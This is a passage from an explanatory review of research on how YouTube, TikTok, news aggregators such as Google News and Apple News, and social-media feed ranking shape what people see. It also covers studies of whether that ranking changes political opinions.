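Most earlier researchers had collected YouTube's recommendations through its data interface, where viewing history doesn't affect the results, and had reached conflicting conclusions. Whittaker and colleagues instead used accounts to watch videos. For two weeks in January and February 2019, they ran three accounts subscribed to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. They watched nothing for the first week. Then, at each visit, they chose seven far-right videos and three neutral ones on one account, did the reverse on another, and left the third idle.

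The team classed a video as extreme if it justified violence or dehumanised a group, and as fringe if it was radical without doing either. The account that favoured far-right videos became twice as likely to be shown extreme content and 1.39 times as likely to be shown fringe content. The other two accounts became about three times less likely to be shown extreme content. YouTube also placed extreme videos higher than moderate ones on the first account's homepage, at median positions of 5 and 10. A similar test on Reddit and a simpler comparison of feeds on Gab, a small network popular with the far right, found no significant increase, although technical faults limited the Gab comparison to five sessions.

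The test shows that YouTube responded to far-right viewing by recommending more far-right videos, but it doesn't show a steady increase. Each treatment had only one account, and only 85 of the 1,443 recommended videos were extreme, about one per visit to the homepage. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019 and said this cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, so the results may not apply to the current system.

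### Replaying real viewing histories

The 2019 test also could not show what a far-right viewer would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) estimated this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using the desktop browsing records of a large US panel. They selected 125 histories of 120 videos each. Heavy far-right viewing appeared in only 1.12% of all histories, so they made it a much larger share of their sample.

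For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same first 60 videos, which gave the recommender the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed fixed rules: take the top sidebar recommendation, pick at random from the sidebar, or pick at random from the homepage. Each video had a partisanship score based on its channel, where 0 is neutral and positive scores lean right. The researchers calculated:

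user preference = score of the person's own videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.20, which is far right on this scale, and the bot that takes the top recommendation averages 0.12, which is right but not far right. The method attributes the difference of 0.08 to the person's choices. Researchers who recorded only the bot would find that YouTube recommends right-wing videos, and those who recorded only the person would find that people watch far-right videos on YouTube. They would need both records to see that the recommendations were more moderate than what the person watched.

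The difference was positive for all three rules and largest for the homepage. It was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. It barely changed over the 60 steps, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues take as a sign that the bots' paths did not become more extreme. A further test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

The team also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. Bots replayed 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. The homepage adjusted more slowly when the bots had first watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30.

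There are two reasons not to attribute the difference entirely to viewers' choices. First, real people had found some of their videos through earlier recommendations, so the recommender had already influenced what was counted as preference. Second, if one of 15 homepage videos is extreme, a bot that picks at random will usually miss it, while a person looking for such material may choose it every time. The recommendations would then be moderate on average but still supply what that person wanted.

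### Newer audits of YouTube

Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, studied what YouTube's French news section showed new viewers during the 2022 presidential campaign. In each of more than 12,000 sessions, a bot with no history opened the section, picked a video at random and let autoplay run for four more. The researchers recorded 1.31 million recommendations and labelled those from politicians with a clear party affiliation.

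Politicians of the far left and far right received nearly all the labelled recommendations. The paper gives two sets of totals that don't match. The smaller set, which fits the paper's other counts, has about 88,000 recommendations for far-left politicians and 15,000 for far-right ones, compared with roughly 1,000 for the left, centre and right combined. By those totals, recommendations for far-left and far-right politicians made up about 8% of everything YouTube recommended.

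The imbalance was there at the first step and grew only slightly afterwards, so this isn't a rabbit hole. It may also reflect the supply of videos rather than ranking. The left-wing populist Jean-Luc Mélenchon has long been a prominent YouTuber, and Figeac and colleagues found only five channels from the moderate left and two from the centre among the 1,000 most recommended. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the recommender's influence from the supply of videos. However, between the first and fifth steps, recommendations of established news outlets fell by 28.6%, while those of politicians and independent creators rose by 27.5%.

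On Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, recommendations appear to drift away from political videos and toward entertainment. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) describes chains of 50 recommendations that started from more than 2,000 videos about the South China Sea dispute and a similar number on general subjects. The researchers repeated each chain with three viewing times, from three seconds to the full video. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that a large Shorts audit on this dispute and a Taiwanese presidential election found a rapid shift to entertainment and other non-political videos. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) likewise cites evidence of drift from controversial videos to apolitical ones.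 On this evidence, someone who started with a serious news clip would be more likely to end up with entertainment than propaganda, which is reassuring about extremism but doesn't help a person who wanted to follow the news.

These newer studies found no evidence of a general shift towards extreme videos on YouTube. But none repeats the test with replayed histories, so the finding that recommendations moderate what partisans watch still rests on data from desktop viewing in early 2023.

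### How quickly TikTok narrows a feed

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, plays one video after another, and a new user can start without following anyone. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the feed adapts. Their automated accounts searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. The accounts then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest, while comparison accounts skipped everything.

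| Topic | On-topic videos out of 200 | Comparison account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 (44.5%) | 17 (8.5%) |
| Sports betting | 89 (44.5%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| Fitness | 76 (38%) | 3 (1.5%) |

Sports betting was about 30 times as common in the feed of an account that watched it. The researchers then copied the accounts' viewing histories to new accounts to test different behaviour from the same starting point. In a first test with cooking, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5% cooking videos over the next 200. Skipping them reduced the share to 16%, and pressing "Not interested" reduced it to 4.75%, close to the level for an account with no history. But that button is hard to find, because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video.

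The effect didn't always last. In 15 longer runs, some accounts went back to watching the topic after rejecting it for 200 videos. Accounts that had only skipped videos got significantly more of the topic again in 11 runs, and accounts that had pressed "Not interested" in five. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse". It happened only after an account started watching the topic again, so the button didn't stop working by itself, but a person trying to give up gambling might well watch a betting video in a weak moment.

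Pecher and colleagues found that narrowing depends heavily on the topic. In September 2025, 32 of their accounts watched 25 videos on one side of a disputed subject, then used TikTok for up to an hour a day for 15 days. They watched and liked videos that matched their side, along with any cooking videos that came up. The eight accounts assigned to US politics saw 5,117 political videos in total, and politics soon made up 60–80% of their feeds. The eight flat-earth accounts saw 735 videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts six. Cooking gradually took over the feeds of these three groups.

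Accounts that showed interest in one side of US politics mostly saw videos from that side, and the mix did not shift towards either side over time. This fits a filter bubble better than a rabbit hole. The decline of the misinformation topics is encouraging, but those accounts also showed interest in cooking, which gave TikTok something else to recommend. It might not have that alternative for a person with only one strong interest.

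### What bots can show about vulnerable viewers

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts and found that lingering on videos about depression could fill a feed with similar material. Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to people. A bot with a single interest may exaggerate the narrowing, because most people also watch videos about other things, such as football, recipes and friends. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users' feeds would be as personalised.

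Bots can also understate personalisation. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed viewing records donated by 347 real users. They counted a video as personalised if it was linked to the person's earlier behaviour, such as by sharing a hashtag with a video the person had recently liked. Among the 220 people with long enough records, a little over half of the first 1,000 videos were personalised by this measure, compared with 31% for bots that behaved at random and 20% when the researchers shuffled videos between users. Allowing for chance matches, they estimate that TikTok tailored 30–50% of the videos to the person's interests.

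In the most personalised group of users, 74% of videos counted as personalised, compared with 31% in the least personalised group, the same as for the bots. This suggests that bots which behave at random resemble the people whose feeds adapt least. The most personalised users liked 14% of the videos they saw and the least personalised liked 3%. This doesn't prove that liking videos causes narrowing, because the researchers used likes to decide which videos counted as personalised.

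Neither bots nor donated records measure a viewer's vulnerability. A bot can linger on videos about depression, but it can't become depressed and linger longer as a result. Donated records capture real behaviour but not the donor's state of mind, and people in distress may be less likely to volunteer. Users have complained that TikTok's "Not interested" button doesn't work, which Kaplan and colleagues think is compatible with their results. A fall from 30% to 5% is a clear statistical effect, but someone recovering from an eating disorder may still find one video in 20 too many.

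### How engagement rewards and personalisation combine

Audits show what a platform recommends, but not which part of its design is responsible. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small ranking system in which they could change the rules. It sorts articles by popularity, and each click adds points:

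points = (1 + ηh) × (1 − λd)

Here h is 1 if the reader also likes or shares the article and 0 if not, and η is the bonus for a like or share. The system keeps separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers. The variable d is 0 in the ranking for the reader's own group and 1 in the other two. λ sets the degree of personalisation. At 0 everyone sees the same ranking, and at 1 each group's ranking is unaffected by the other groups.

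Suppose a centrist article gets 100 clicks and 35 likes or shares, including 30 clicks and 10 likes or shares from right-leaning readers. A far-right article gets 80 clicks and 40 likes or shares, including 70 clicks and 35 likes or shares from right-leaning readers.

| Ranking rule | Centrist article | Far-right article |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only, one ranking for all (η = 0, λ = 0) | 100 | 80 |
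| Large bonus, one ranking for all (η = 100, λ = 0) | 3,600 | 4,080 |
| Large bonus, right-leaning readers' own ranking (η = 100, λ = 1) | 1,030 | 3,570 |

The bonus puts the far-right article slightly ahead, and personalisation widens that lead to more than three to one among right-leaning readers. The higher position then brings the article more clicks, which raise its score further.

The answer depends on how readers behave, so researchers first showed 432 Americans articles in random order. People preferred articles from their own side, and each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click. Readers with strong views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

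In the main experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. Some rankings counted only clicks and were the same for everyone, while others had the large bonus and full personalisation. The personalised rankings increased clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side by about 20%, mostly in place of centrist news. Extreme choices became more common on all four topics (gender, vaccination, immigration and climate), though the increase for climate was not statistically significant. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers also moved further apart on every topic except gender.

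The experiment tested personalisation and the bonus only together. In simulations, each had an effect by itself, and personalisation separated the two sides more than the bonus did. The settings were also extreme, since a like or share counted 100 times as much as a click. Participants had to open one of ten labelled articles about the same event, which is unlike scrolling through a feed. The team measured what participants read, not whether their views changed.

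These results don't contradict the finding that YouTube's recommendations have a moderating effect, because the studies made different comparisons. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with a person's own choices, while D'Ignazi and colleagues compared one ranking with another. YouTube's recommendations could be more moderate than what a far-right viewer chooses and still be more extreme than another ranking system's.

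### Averages and tails

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a new ranking reduces the share of extreme videos by one percentage point for 990 viewers and raises it by 40 points for the other ten. A study that measured only the average would show a decrease of 0.59 points.

This arithmetic doesn't overturn the YouTube result, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked specifically at heavy far-right viewers and found that recommendations had the strongest moderating effect on them. But their heaviest group contained only 17 viewing histories, and their measure of partisanship wouldn't detect a feed full of betting tips or videos about self-harm.

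Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, began by identifying people who had become more extreme. In August 2021 and again a year later, they asked 1,100 US adults how willing they were to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs. They classed 158 people, or 14.4%, as more extreme the second time. That share largely reflects the definition, which counted anyone whose change was more than one standard deviation above the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people would meet that definition, whatever caused the change.

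Only 52 of the 158 had usable YouTube histories. The videos they watched scored 6.8% higher for angry language and 13% higher for language expressing grievance than those watched by 286 people whose views had stayed stable. But both scores fell over the year in the group that became more extreme, whereas a rabbit hole would have raised them. The study recorded what people watched, not what YouTube recommended, so angrier people may have looked for angrier videos themselves.

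Rare harms are hard to find in samples of this size. TikTok has more than a billion monthly users, so a harm to one in 1,000 of them would affect more than a million people. A random sample of 347 users, the number who donated their TikTok records, would have a 71% chance of including none of the people affected.

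## How do news aggregators choose stories?

A news aggregator usually has to identify the main events before it picks articles about them, whereas a social feed ranks posts one at a time. Forty publishers may cover a fire at a chemical plant, and a reader doesn't want forty versions of the same report, so aggregators group articles by event. They also judge publishers as well as individual articles, and consider freshness and location. Some employ editors. Engagement still matters, especially in personalised sections, which are tailored using what people read.

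### Choosing the event, then the article

Some news sections, such as the headlines in Google News, are the same for everyone with the same language and country settings. Google says its software fills these sections by first identifying the day's major stories, based mainly on what publishers are writing about, and then selecting articles for each story by factors such as prominence, freshness and the authority of the source. The fire would count as a major story because many newsrooms had covered it, even if few people had clicked on their reports.

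Google lists seven ranking factors: relevance, location, prominence, authoritativeness, freshness, usability and interests. According to an older Google help page, signs of authority include links from other prominent websites on the subject and whether "other people value the source for similar queries". The second sign could be a measure of engagement, but Google doesn't say how it judges what people value.

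Google also says its news algorithms are not designed to use political leanings, commercial relationships or personal information. Yet its personalised sections, such as "For you" and local news, use interests that Google infers from a person's past activity on its products and YouTube, depending on their settings. Google doesn't explain how this fits with excluding personal information. It publishes no weights for any factor and tells publishers, "We can't provide much feedback regarding ranking."

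One of Google's patents, which PPC Land describes, shows how a publisher's reputation could enter the score:

new score = α × article's existing score + β × source's score

Suppose the article score has a weight (α) of 0.6 and the source score has a weight (β) of 0.4. The regional newspaper's eyewitness report on the fire has an article score of 0.80 and a source score of 0.30, so its total is 0.60. A national broadcaster's summary has an article score of 0.60 and a source score of 0.90, so its total is 0.72 and it ranks first. A rule like this can keep hoax sites out, but it can also rank a well-known outlet's summary above the original reporting. The patent doesn't show what Google uses today.

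### Feeds built on interests

In February, Google (2026) announced an update to its personalised Discover feed, meant to show more local content, less clickbait and more in-depth articles from sites with expertise. Google judges expertise by topic, so a local news site with a gardening section could qualify as an expert on gardening, but a film review site with a single gardening article probably would not. Google said its tests showed that people found the new version "more useful and worthwhile", but did not say how it had measured this.

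Google's advice to publishers, as Search Engine Journal reports it, warns against misleading previews and appeals to outrage or morbid curiosity. Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, describes slides from Google showing that Discover also uses signals developed to detect AI slop in Search. An eligibility check filters out items that are low-quality or violate its policies. Discover thus appears to combine predicted interest with limits on how publishers may attract it, though Google doesn't disclose how it weighs the two. Consultants try to work out what Google doesn't disclose. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Google Discover Architecture*, infers parts of the system from data that Google's app generates, and warns that Google can change any of it.

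Toutiao, the Chinese news app owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, relies more openly on engagement. In a public talk in January 2018, its algorithm architect Cao Huanhuan described a model that uses features of the article, the user and the situation. Its measurable targets included clicks, reading time, likes, comments and shares. Cao said the model couldn't do everything the company wanted, so Toutiao also pinned important news and demoted clickbait. Cao named the kinds of signal the model used but didn't give their weights.

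### Editors and an algorithm in the same app

In 2019, Apple News used both editors and an algorithm to choose stories, which offered a rare chance to compare the two. Its American editors chose five Top Stories from 100 to 200 pitches a day, while software picked the Trending Stories shown below. In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) used a simulated iPhone to record both lists for 62 days.

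| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Different sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the top three sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share from the top ten sources | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Evenness of sources (0 to 1) | 0.780 | 0.689 |

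The two lists had almost the same number of sources, but the algorithm relied much more heavily on a few of them. Their subjects differed too. Phrases typical of Trending Stories included "Kate Middleton", "found dead" and "Florida man", while those typical of Top Stories included "Affordable Care Act" and "Brexit deal".

This comparison covers one algorithm, in a section meant to show what was popular, so it doesn't prove that editors always choose a wider range. In an earlier study of the British app, 75% of 1,031 Top Stories came from six publishers.

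Bandy and Diakopoulos found no sign that Apple personalised Trending Stories. Every headline in 83 screenshots from real users also appeared on their simulated phone, either at the same time or just before the latest update. Moving a second simulated phone to all 50 state capitals made no difference. The heavy reliance on a few outlets therefore affected everyone who opened the section. An earlier audit of Google News similarly found that people with different politics got very similar recommendations, and that five outlets supplied 49% of the stories.

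### Three ways to score the same list

A simple score for diversity is the probability that two items picked at random from a list will differ:

diversity = 1 − Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of items, and n_k is the number in category k, which can be a publisher, a topic or a viewpoint. Suppose Ana's aggregator could show her either of two lists, each with six articles about the city council. In list A, six publishers each cover the council's response to the fire, and five of them criticise it. In list B, one newspaper covers six different council decisions, with three articles critical and three supportive.

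| | Source diversity | Topic diversity | Viewpoint diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| List B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

An audit that counted only publishers would give list A a perfect score and list B zero, even though B offers a better balance of opinion.

Measures of evenness can give a perfect score to a list with only one source. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every source in a list has an equal share, and it approaches 1 when a few sources take nearly everything. In an audit of Google's Top Stories box, the search term "united nations" had a Gini coefficient of 0 because only one source appeared, the United Nations' own website.

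All of these measures describe what an aggregator displays. Exposure diversity, as Bandy and Diakopoulos use the term, concerns what people read, and a varied list does little to increase it for someone who always opens the same newspaper. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, cautions that clicks are an incomplete record of attention and that a mix of categories and publishers is not the same as a mix of ideologies.

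An audit of Google Discover can reach different conclusions depending on what it measures. NewzDash, a company that tracks news sites' visibility, compared US feeds before and after Discover's February update. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Discover Update*, the range of topics grew, while in some markets fewer publishers got most of the exposure. Local articles in California's top 100 placements rose from 10 to 16, as Google had promised. These were early results, and Search Engine Journal notes that NewzDash sells Discover monitoring tools. Discover is also harder for outsiders to audit than a list that everyone sees, because each user's feed depends on a private history.

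### Do Google's news results lean left?

*Search as News Curator* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2019) audited Google's Top Stories box. In November 2017, the researchers ran each of 188 search terms about serious news every minute for at least 24 hours, without a user history. They recorded the three articles in the box each time, which produced 927,494 impressions. CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post accounted for 23% of these impressions, and 20 outlets accounted for just over half.

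Left-leaning outlets received 62.4% of impressions, right-leaning outlets 11.3%, and unrated outlets the remaining 26.3%. The ratings are based on the politics of the Facebook users who shared each outlet's articles, so they don't directly measure how an outlet reports. Even if every unrated outlet had leaned right, left-leaning outlets would still have received a clear majority of impressions.

A larger supply of articles from left-leaning outlets explains part of the gap. In GDELT, a global news database, the same search terms returned 2.2 times as many articles from left-leaning outlets as from right-leaning ones. The ratio in the Top Stories box was 3.2, so Google's selection widened the gap. The ratio by impressions was 5.5, because each left-leaning article appeared more often on average. The GDELT baseline is rough, since 84% of its articles came from outlets without a rating.

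In CJR's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019), Diakopoulos accepts that the audit can't show why some sources dominate. Software that ignored politics could still produce this result by favouring outlets that have many links or publish quickly. Articles less than a day old received 83.5% of impressions, which favours large newsrooms.

Newer audits had similar findings. According to notes on snurb.info, a 2024 audit used 60 to 120 automated agents to collect about 305,000 search results and found that right-leaning sources were less visible in Google's news block. In April 2026, AllSides, a company that rates media bias, reported that 50% of the articles it sampled from Apple News came from left-leaning outlets and 2% from right-leaning ones. For Bing News, the figures were 72% and 5%. Dallas Express, which reported the findings, calls the sampled sections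 human-curated, whereas Google says that software picks its top stories. These percentages also don't show how much of the imbalance comes from an aggregator's choices and how much from the supply of articles.

Search results also depend on what people search for. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) recorded the Google results that participants saw during two US elections and the links they followed. The study covered 275 participants in 2018 and 418 in 2020, with more than 328,000 search results, according to Northeastern University. Participants' party identification was only weakly and inconsistently related to how much partisan or unreliable news Google showed them. It was more consistently related to the results they clicked on, and most strongly related to their overall browsing.

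Unreliable news was also rarer in the search results than among the links people followed, and Nature Asia reports that this gap was largest for strongly right-wing users. Similarly, YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than partisan viewers' own choices. The search findings are good evidence against a filter bubble in Google Search. But the study compared people with one another, so it doesn't rule out a lean that affects everybody's results equally, which is what the Top Stories audit measured.

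### What a ranking change costs a publisher

Trielli and Diakopoulos estimated from traffic data that an hour in the middle position of Google's Top Stories box would raise an article's visits from Google by 15.5%.

Since then, publishers have come to depend more on Discover than on search. Discover's share of Google's traffic to news publishers rose from 37% to 67.5% in two years, according to NewzDash data reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* (2025). These shares don't show how total traffic changed, but the increase leaves publishers more exposed to losses on Discover. If a publisher with a 67.5% share lost 46% of its Discover traffic, as Reach reportedly did, its traffic from Google would fall by 31%, compared with 17% for a publisher with a 37% share.

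PPC Land reports that several publishers lost all their Google Discover traffic within 48 hours of a Google update in December 2025, including some that had been getting 300,000 impressions a day. These publishers can't easily tell whether Google now rates their sites lower, readers have lost interest or other kinds of content have taken their place, so they don't know whether to change their journalism, their headlines or neither.

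Google has begun to give more warning of changes to its search rankings. In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), required it to rank organic search results by objective criteria and give sufficient notice of changes (CMA, *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026). Google's new documentation covers advance notice of significant ranking updates and a British appeal route (Southern, *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates*, 2026). The Professional Publishers Association welcomed the requirement but told Press Gazette that a six-month exemption for experiments with new search features gives Google too much leeway.

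### When the aggregator writes the story

Aggregators traditionally sent readers to other publishers' articles. Google now also answers many searches with AI Overviews, which combine several sources into one text. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), who collected results for 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, argue that this gives Google unprecedented editorial control. When Google summarizes sources instead of listing links, it decides which facts to include and whose account to believe, rather than leaving readers to compare the sources themselves.

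Discover is changing in the same way. In June 2026 Google began replacing some publishers' links with AI-written posts that summarise several related stories, according to *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026). Tobitt describes the feature as sporadic so far, but Marfeel's *Google Discover’s Shift to AI, Youtube and X* reports that AI summaries make up 51% of the feed in the US, Brazil and Mexico. Marfeel sells analytics to publishers, and Press Gazette reports that these three countries appear to be test markets.

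The share of summaries a reader sees also depends on how far they scroll. In Marfeel's US data, which PPC Land breaks down by position, summaries fill 21.6% of the first five places, 13.9% of the next five, 56% of places 11 to 20 and 82.7% after that. A reader would therefore find summaries in about 18% of the first ten places and about 37% of the first 20. Marfeel also found that 77% of the US summaries led to a click on YouTube, which Google owns, rather than to the publishers whose work they used.

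In December 2026 Google began showing publishers how many clicks they get from its AI features. Google says that half of the sites that appear there daily have a higher click rate in those features than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, reports that this wasn't true of most of the sites he checked, and that the gap between visibility and clicks was especially wide in Discover. He acknowledges that his sites aren't a fair sample. Google's reports can't show how many readers would have visited a site without the AI summary.

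*Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) describes an internal Google roadmap for an AI-driven Discover that could tell people about events no publisher has covered. This might help in a town without a newspaper. But Google chooses news based on what publishers write about and which of them have authority, and neither would help it check a story that has no publisher.

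### Adding editors' judgement to the score

Newspapers and public broadcasters also recommend stories, but they can include their own editors' judgement in the ranking. At Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, editors rate news items on their news value, how long they will stay current, and how well they reflect the broadcaster's public-service values. Software uses these ratings to order the stories, so a new report can top the list before anyone has clicked on it.

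A newspaper could combine such ratings with predicted engagement:

score = predicted click probability + w × editor's rating

Suppose the newspaper scores each story by adding its click probability to w times an editor's rating. The budget report has a click probability of 0.03 and a rating of 0.9, while a story about the mayor's expenses has 0.05 and 0.2. The expenses story ranks first when w is zero, but the budget report leads by 0.075 to 0.060 when w is 0.05. The two scores are equal when w is about 0.029. By setting w, the newspaper can state how many expected clicks it is willing to give up for a story its editors consider important.

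The ratings are only as good as the editors' judgment, and the editors may share blind spots. Rating articles also takes staff time. A newsroom can rate its own output, but an aggregator that handles millions of articles would need software to imitate its editors' ratings, and that software would need checking too.

Public datasets also limit researchers who want to build news recommenders that take diversity into account, as the title of *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) indicates. Microsoft's widely used MIND dataset records which articles people saw on its news service and which they clicked. A competition based on it ranked systems by how well they predicted those clicks. If most readers had clicked on an expenses story, a system that put a budget report first would have lost points, even if its editors had good reasons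 for that order.

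## Does feed ranking change political opinions?

Feed ranking can shift some political opinions slightly, but the results differ by platform and by what researchers measure. In a 2023 experiment on X, people who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one became slightly more conservative on policy and current events. Those who switched the other way did not change their views, and neither did Facebook and Instagram users whom Meta moved to a chronological feed in 2020. Neither experiment found an effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the opposing one. A third experiment moved hostile posts up or down the feed, and this changed how people felt about the opposing party.

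### Which politicians Twitter's ranking favoured

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used this group to measure how ranking affected the reach of posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. They measured amplification as a percentage increase over the chronological feed, so 100% means that a party reached twice as large a share of users in the ranked feed. In every country except Germany, ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the UK (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate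 ones.

For individual politicians, however, amplification had no significant relationship with party. Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's reach from 10 users in 100 to 20. In the chronological feed, no user sees both politicians from a party, so each party reaches 20 users. If ten users see both of party A's politicians in the ranked feed, party A reaches 30, an amplification of 50%. If party B's audiences still don't overlap, party B reaches 40, an amplification of 100%.

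Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, did not establish why the right gained more. They think their figures understate the effect, because users with chronological feeds still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. They measured who saw the posts, but not whether anyone found them persuasive.

### What happened when Meta switched ranking off

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics tested whether feed ranking changes political opinions. In August they recruited adults through survey invitations at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw a chronological feed while the rest kept the ranked one. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the study, which *Science* published in 2023.

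The table shows how the switch changed Facebook feeds. The first three rows use figures from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The chronological shares in those rows are calculated from the percentage changes it reports. The other two rows come from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

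| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Sources that share the user's politics | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Sources with opposing politics | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Instagram feeds changed less. Participants with the chronological feed also used the apps less. They spent about a fifth less time each day than those with the ranked feed: 37% more than the average US user, compared with 73% more for the ranked group.

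Guess and colleagues had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation. They found no significant effect on affective polarisation, how far apart the two sides were on issues, political knowledge or whether people said they voted. In a blog post on the results, Tom Cunningham (2023) put the effect on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations. He also noted that the surveys measured attitudes after an average of about six weeks on the new feed, not the full three months.

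Other experiments in the project kept the ranked feed but changed what it showed. One removed reshared posts from Facebook, which cut the political news participants saw by more than half and lowered their knowledge of the news. Another reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarisation.

The project's latest results concern sources that repeatedly publish falsehoods. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) found that most users saw little from these sources and that exposure was highly concentrated. For three months the team removed such posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users, and none of ten outcomes changed on either platform. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher, explains in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social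 media is rare* (2026) that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. It also missed any source that Meta's fact-checkers hadn't caught at least twice.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Around the election, Meta also made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes affected the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues were using for comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that readers could therefore mistake a feed with unusually little misinformation for Facebook's normal one. In a separate set of Meta's data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from 3 November.

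The experiment found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share of such content by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been 1.32 times as large without them (1 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been about 22%. The drop coincided with only the last seven of the 13 weeks, which suggests a smaller correction, although a surge in election falsehoods may have masked part of the measures' effect. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently. On these figures, the measures account for a substantial part of the gap but probably not all of it.

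This calculation concerns what people saw. Bagchi and colleagues did not re-estimate the effects on opinion, but their criticism also applies to those estimates. If Facebook's usual ranking affects opinions partly through the material Meta was suppressing, a comparison with the cleaner feed would understate the usual ranking's influence.

*Science* published the critique in September 2024 with an editorial and a reply from the original authors. They had already cautioned in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the project's original publications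 explicitly mentioned the changes.

A general announcement of the measures would not have been enough to correct the results, because researchers would need the dates and settings of all 63 to estimate what an ordinary feed would have shown. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that a leaked congressional memo describes only 12 of them. Some of those 12 reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely the software rated it to be hateful or to incite violence, so a post rated 70% likely to be hate speech would lose 70% of its distribution.

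### Switching X's ranking on and off

Meta's experiment could only test what happens when people stop using a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. They didn't need X's cooperation because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants received $2.50 for using their assigned feed and completing the final survey.

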